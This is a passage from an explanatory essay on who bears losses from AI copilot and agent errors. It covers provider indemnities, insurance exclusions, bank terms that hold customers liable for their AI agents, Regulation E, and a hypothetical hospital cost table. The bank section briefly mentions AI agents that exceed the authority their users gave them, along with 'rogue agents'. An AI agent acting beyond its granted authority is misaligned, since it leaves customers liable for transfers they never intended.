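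Under the copyright promises, the provider carries the risk instead of the customer. This makes sense because the provider chose the training data and can build a filter, while a programmer who has never seen that data cannot tell whether ten lines of code resemble someone else's. It also makes sense for the provider to require customers to leave the filter on. A provider could make a similar promise about outdated doses if it were willing to require hospitals to connect the copilot to their current prescriptions.

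Insurance may not cover losses that a copilot's provider does not pay for. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses for general business policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. A company whose insurer has added one could recover a year's fees from its provider and nothing from its insurer. Professional and medical policies use different wording, so a hospital or law firm should check its own policy before relying on a copilot.

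### Banks and other people's agents

Banks have recently moved to make customers pay for AI agents' mistakes. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports warnings from three American banks. In *Banks warn customers*, Mark (2026) counts six banks with such terms and writes that Citi may treat a thief's transfers as authorised if an agent leaked the customer's login details.

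JPMorgan's terms, which predate the headlines, support the reports. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), in its 18 March version, states that the bank will treat an agent's actions "as if they were taken by you personally". Customers are responsible if the agent misunderstands their instructions, does something unintended or exceeds the authority they gave it. They must monitor the agent themselves, since the bank does not promise to screen the agent's transactions. "Agent" includes any software that acts for the customer, autonomously or not. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, reports that in October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, went further and said the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts.

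The terms do not settle who pays in every case. A federal rule called Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank's contract cannot remove that protection. Under the rule, a customer who gives a friend her password is normally liable for the friend's transfers, even those that exceed the authority she gave, until she tells the bank to stop allowing them. JPMorgan's clause on agents that exceed their authority is similar. But if a criminal steals the login details from an agent, the bank would usually have to refund most of the money, because the customer never authorised the criminal. Mark notes that nobody has settled whether the new terms can get around the rule. Under JPMorgan's own agreement, its limits on liability apply only as far as the law permits.

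A customer who can't recover her loss from the bank could seek compensation from the agent's provider, but the provider's terms would probably cap it at $100 or a year's fees. In Europe, the new directive would not help her either, because her loss is purely financial. She has the least protection of any user in these examples and is also the least likely to have read the terms.

### Three ways to divide the loss

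The rules above make different parties bear the losses, and a legislature could choose more deliberately who pays. It might make the user pay, make the provider pay, or make each pay for the losses it could have prevented more cheaply than the other. The last idea comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them.

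Suppose nurses at one hospital sign 10,000 AI-drafted notes a year. Without precautions, ten of the notes each lead to a bleed that costs $60,000. In six cases, the model chose an outdated dose. In the other four, a doctor changed the dose after the model wrote the draft, so only the ward can know about the change.

The provider can fix its model for $1 million, or $10,000 for each of 100 hospitals, and the fix prevents all six outdated doses. The ward can spend $10,000 a year on checking for late changes, which prevents the other four bleeds. It could also check every dose against the full chart for another $40,000, but tired nurses would catch only three of the six outdated doses. The figures are invented, and the table assumes that each side takes a precaution only if it saves that side money.

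| Who pays for the harm | What the hospital does | What the provider does | Cost of precautions | Cost of remaining bleeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's hospital | Both checks | Nothing | $50,000 | $180,000 | $230,000 |
| The provider | Nothing | Fixes the model | $10,000 | $240,000 | $250,000 |
| Whoever could prevent each bleed most cheaply | Checks for late changes | Fixes the model | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

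Making the user pay gives the people closest to the patient a strong reason to check the copilot's output, which is also the point of sanctioning lawyers. The main weakness is that users pay for defects they cannot see or repair. In theory, the hospital would pay $10,000 for a fix that saves it $210,000, but it would first have to know about the defect. A single lawyer or a small clinic also cannot make a provider change its model, and a few hospitals may hope that others will pay for the fix.

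A provider that pays has a strong reason to find its model's faults, and it can spread the cost through its prices. The example probably exaggerates the usual objection, that users become careless, since nurses don't want to hurt their patients and can lose their licences. But a provider that had to pay for everything might refuse to sell to small clinics, or charge more than they could afford.

Dividing losses by who could have prevented them most cheaply does best in the table because the table contains all the facts. A court has to establish those facts afterwards, with each side's experts claiming that the other could have prevented the bleed for less. The dispute might cost more than the $60,000, and the patient shouldn't have to wait for it to be settled. Many legal systems let an injured person collect the full amount from any one of those responsible, who then divide it among themselves.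 To divide it, they need evidence of where the wrong dose came from. If the hospital has kept only the signed note, it will struggle to prove that the provider should pay.
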